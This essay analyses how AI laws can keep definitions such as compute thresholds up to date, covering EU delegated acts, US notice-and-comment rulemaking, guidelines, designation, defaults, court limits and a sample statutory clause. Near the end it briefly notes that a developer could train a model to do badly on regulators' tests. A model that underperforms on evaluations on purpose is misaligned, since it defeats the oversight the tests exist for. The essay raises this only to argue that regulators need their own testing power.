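A regulator can enforce a law whose definition is still open if the law specifies what applies today and who can change it. Lawmakers have several tools for this, which differ in who acts, how quickly, and whether the courts must accept the result.

### EU delegated acts

A delegated act lets the European Commission change part of an EU law without sending the law back through the legislature. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) allows this only for "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

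The EU AI Act's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the delegated act, and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. If both announce early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid.

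A new compute threshold could therefore take effect within about six months of adoption. Nobody knows how long the Commission would need to prepare one, because by July 2026, almost two years after it got the power to change the threshold, it had not done so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update. The objection period can't explain that delay, since it starts only after the Commission adopts a change.

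The European Commission's instructions may be part of the problem. *Article 51* requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms. Officials could follow this text faithfully and either raise the threshold to keep up with the leading models or lower it to account for better algorithms.

### American rulemaking

An American agency usually changes a binding definition through "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal for comment, answers the comments, publishes the final rule and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. These figures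 are for rules in general, and changing one number might take less time. A White House review typically adds several months for economically important rules.

Agencies can skip steps in rulemaking for "good cause". One agency relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the market a month ahead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Commerce Department also waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can write a faster procedure into a statute, for example by letting a rule take effect before the public comments on it. But it can't copy the EU's objection procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't keep a veto over agency decisions. It has to pass a new law to overturn one.

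If an agency can change only the number in a definition, updating it quickly won't help once the measure itself becomes obsolete. The American controls on exporting supercomputers are an example. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, to 85,000 million by January 2001, and the Bush administration more than doubled it a year later. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

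### Guidelines

Guidelines are often the quickest tool because an agency can publish them without a lawmaking procedure. The Commission settled its 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models within three months of first proposing a number. However, its guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, and it released only a draft, on 19 May, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

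Guidelines don't bind the courts, but companies tend to follow them. The law firm Gowling WLG recommended treating even the draft as a roadmap, calling this "the only sensible approach for most businesses". That advice is reasonable when the office that writes the guidelines also enforces the law. It works less well when many authorities enforce the law, or when competitors and customers can sue, because a court may later prefer a different reading.

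### Deciding about one model at a time

An agency can also designate a particular model without changing the general definition, as the Commission can under the AI Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months. American pesticide law grants a similar power. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that its definition of "pest" includes any organism that the head of the responsible agency "declares to be a pest".

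Designation suits rare cases, because officials don't have to find wording that fits every future model. It would be slow for regulating hundreds of models, and officials first have to learn that a dangerous model exists. There are no public figures on how long the Commission takes to designate a model.

A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which usually knows the most about its own model. The law has to specify whether duties apply while the regulator considers the company's argument. If they don't, every developer has a reason to argue, even with a weak case, because arguing delays its duties. There are no public figures on how long these arguments take under the AI Act.

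### Reviews, expiry dates and defaults

A scheduled review requires someone to look at the definition regularly, but it changes little if the reviewer can only give advice, as in California.

An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, but if they miss it, the duties may lapse along with the definition. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for a federal chemical security programme expire. Officials could no longer enforce its rules at sites holding dangerous chemicals, although nobody had concluded that the sites were safe. The AI Act applies the expiry date to the Commission's power to amend the threshold, not to the threshold itself. If Parliament or the Council refuses to renew that power in 2029, the existing threshold stays in force.

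A default determines what applies until someone acts. Under California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, if the state agency had not adopted new compute figures by January 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. A delay by the agency would therefore not have released any developer from its duties.

The EU considered a riskier default for its high-risk rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission proposed starting these duties once standards and guidance were available, but legislators chose fixed dates. The Commission's proposal also set latest start dates, because without them the standards bodies could have delayed the duties simply by working slowly. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's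 *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

### How long updates have taken

| Definition | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model, 10^22 to 10^23 | Guidelines | 3 months from proposal to final number |
| EU "safety component" | Amending law | Under 8 months from proposal to signature |
| Novichok nerve agents | Treaty list | About 20 months from proposal to effect |
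| US agency rules in general | Notice and comment | 6 months to over 4 years |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Delegated act | Unchanged from August 2024 to July 2026 |

The EU's legislature changed its definition of "safety component" in less time than the average American agency in these estimates takes to make a rule. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), and the legislature signed the law on 8 July 2026. Legislators explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that the old wording did not let providers tell whether their systems qualified. Later changes may not be as fast, because legislators had an unusual reason to hurry this time: the high-risk duties would otherwise have started that August.

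Even the faster agencies are slow compared with AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it falls about 15-fold over the Department of Transportation's average of 1.5 years and about 530-fold over the Food and Drug Administration's 3.5 years.

### Legal limits in the EU

EU courts require legal certainty, which means people must be able to find out their legal obligations. Broad wording can meet this requirement, especially if companies have guidelines to consult, but a duty that depends on a term nobody has explained is open to challenge.

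Article 290 also reserves decisions on the "essential elements" of an area for the legislature. In a 2012 case about border surveillance, the Court of Justice held that these include rules requiring political choices that belong to the legislature. Changing the 10^25 threshold seems permissible, because legislators chose the purpose and left the Commission a technical figure to adjust. The Commission probably could not extend the general-purpose duties to every narrow model.

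Even within this limit, the AI Act lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, using criteria set out in the Act, and each addition brings more companies under the law. Legislators could probably have delegated the technical parts of the general-purpose definition in the same way.

### Legal limits in the United States

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. They are strictest with criminal laws and with laws that restrict speech. In 1982 the Supreme Court said that business regulation can be less precise, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A civil duty to test models that pose a "serious risk" would therefore probably survive, but a prison sentence that depended on the same phrase might not.

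The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking Congress can hand to an agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued for a stricter test that would leave agencies only the details, but in 2025 the Court applied the "intelligible principle" test again and upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service.

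The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle for AI. Since 2022, the Court has used it to require "clear congressional authorization" before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical statute that requires an agency to set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses compute for ten years, then switches to capability tests because a new kind of AI needs little compute. A sceptical court might rule that Congress never clearly approved the switch, even though the statute's words seem to cover it.

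### Can Congress still leave definitions to agencies?

In the introduction to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia claims that a term can't stay open while the rule stays enforceable. Garcia writes that since the *Loper Bright* decision, policymakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies" and have to get definitions right in the statute itself.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must stop deferring to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. But it also held that Congress can still give an agency discretion, and that judges must respect that choice within constitutional limits.

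The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) gives an example of express delegation that the Court cited. A labour statute exempts certain care workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Congress could use almost the same words for "frontier model". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had argued against Chevron deference, also reads the decision as leaving express delegation intact.

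Garcia is right that agencies have lost power. Congress now has to delegate deliberately, so it must guess which words will cause trouble. Flexible terms such as "appropriate" can also delegate some discretion, but according to a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, the examples the Court cited offer little guidance on when such terms do so.

If a statute doesn't delegate a term's definition to an agency, the agency's reading can still persuade a judge. Its weight depends partly on how thorough and consistent the agency has been. Consistency is harder to show in AI regulation than in fisheries, because an agency that revised its reading of "frontier model" every six months would look inconsistent even if each revision was sensible. Congress therefore has more reason to delegate expressly when it expects frequent updates. The decision interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't control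 how state courts in California or New York review agencies.

### Regulating harm without defining AI

Lawmakers can avoid the problem by not defining AI at all. In the handbook's closing essay, Garcia argues that discrimination, deception and unsafe products all existed before AI, so a law can often target them directly. A ban on discriminatory hiring applies whether the employer relies on a language model, a spreadsheet or a manager's judgment, so lawmakers don't have to update it when the technology changes.

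Garcia also warns that definitions can favour the technology that lawmakers already know. American telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made data networks hard to classify. Another part of the handbook offers some evidence for technology-neutral definitions. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill that covers automated decisions of any kind, needed no update. But Congress never passed the bill, so no company has tested its wording in court.

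Leaving a term open works best for harms that people can identify afterwards. A duty to test a model before release has to specify which developers must test, or it would apply to everyone who trains a spam filter. Lawmakers could instead require every developer to take "reasonable care", which would cover a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold misses. But its developer might not realise it had to do anything until a court ruled on the damage. Compensation may be good enough for an ordinary defect, but it is a poor remedy for an epidemic.

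Garcia accepts that lawmakers often have to define AI. A legislature can combine neutral laws for fraud and discrimination with a defined class of models for duties before release.

### A sample clause

The following draft combines a fixed threshold with an override, a named updater and a default. The figures are illustrative. The legislature would list the harms, such as the use of biological weapons, so that the agency doesn't choose the law's purpose.

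> 1. **Covered models.** This Act covers a model if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Agency has designated it.
> 2. **Testing.** A developer whose model used more than 10^24 operations in training shall run the Agency's tests for listed harms, send the Agency the results, and wait 30 days before releasing the model.
> 3. **Exemption.** The Agency shall exempt a model that exceeds 10^25 operations if the developer shows that the model gives no substantial help in causing a listed harm. The Agency shall decide within 60 days. The model stays covered until then.
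> 4. **Designation.** The Agency may designate any model, whatever its compute, that could give substantial help in causing a listed harm. It shall first send the developer its reasons and allow 14 days for a reply.
> 5. **Updating.** The Agency may by rule change the figures in this section, or replace training compute with another measure, to identify models that could give substantial help in causing a listed harm.
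> 6. **Default.** The figures in this section apply until a rule replaces them, except that the testing figure halves every six months, but does not fall below 10^23.

The testing threshold exists because the agency needs information to make a designation. A training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a developer at that scale can probably afford some tests. The 30-day wait gives the agency about two weeks to study the results before it has to send its reasons.

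| Model | Training compute | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, if Meta released it now | 3.8 × 10^25 | The Act covers it automatically, and Meta asks for an exemption | Probably exempt within 60 days |
| Startup's model that gives substantial help with biological weapons | 7 × 10^24 | The startup has to test it, and the results lead the agency to designate it | Covered before release |
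| Model that only transcribes speech | 2 × 10^24 | The developer tests it and finds no dangerous abilities | No further duties |

Under California's current definition, none of these models would be a frontier model. The European threshold would cover only Llama.

The halving in the default gives the agency more time to act. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, another developer could match the startup's model with less than 10^24 operations after about 13 months, and a fixed testing threshold would then miss it. With the halving, the threshold would not miss such a model until about 28 months had passed. The drawback is that more small developers would have to run tests, since a run of 10^23 operations costs only about $140,000. If the 60-fold estimate of progress is closer to correct, the halving would help much less and the agency would have to act within months.

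The clause also depends on test results that reflect what a model can do. A developer could train its model to do badly on the tests, so the agency would need the power to run its own tests. And if a developer releases the parameters of a dangerous model trained below the testing threshold, a later designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies already released.

An American court would find that the updating paragraph expressly delegates power to the agency and states a purpose to guide it. The mention of "another measure" also addresses the major questions problem, though a court might want Congress to name capability tests explicitly. In the EU, Article 290 would probably allow the Commission to change the figures, but replacing compute as the measure is closer to a political choice. EU legislators would be safer listing the permitted measures in the law and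 letting the Commission choose among them.
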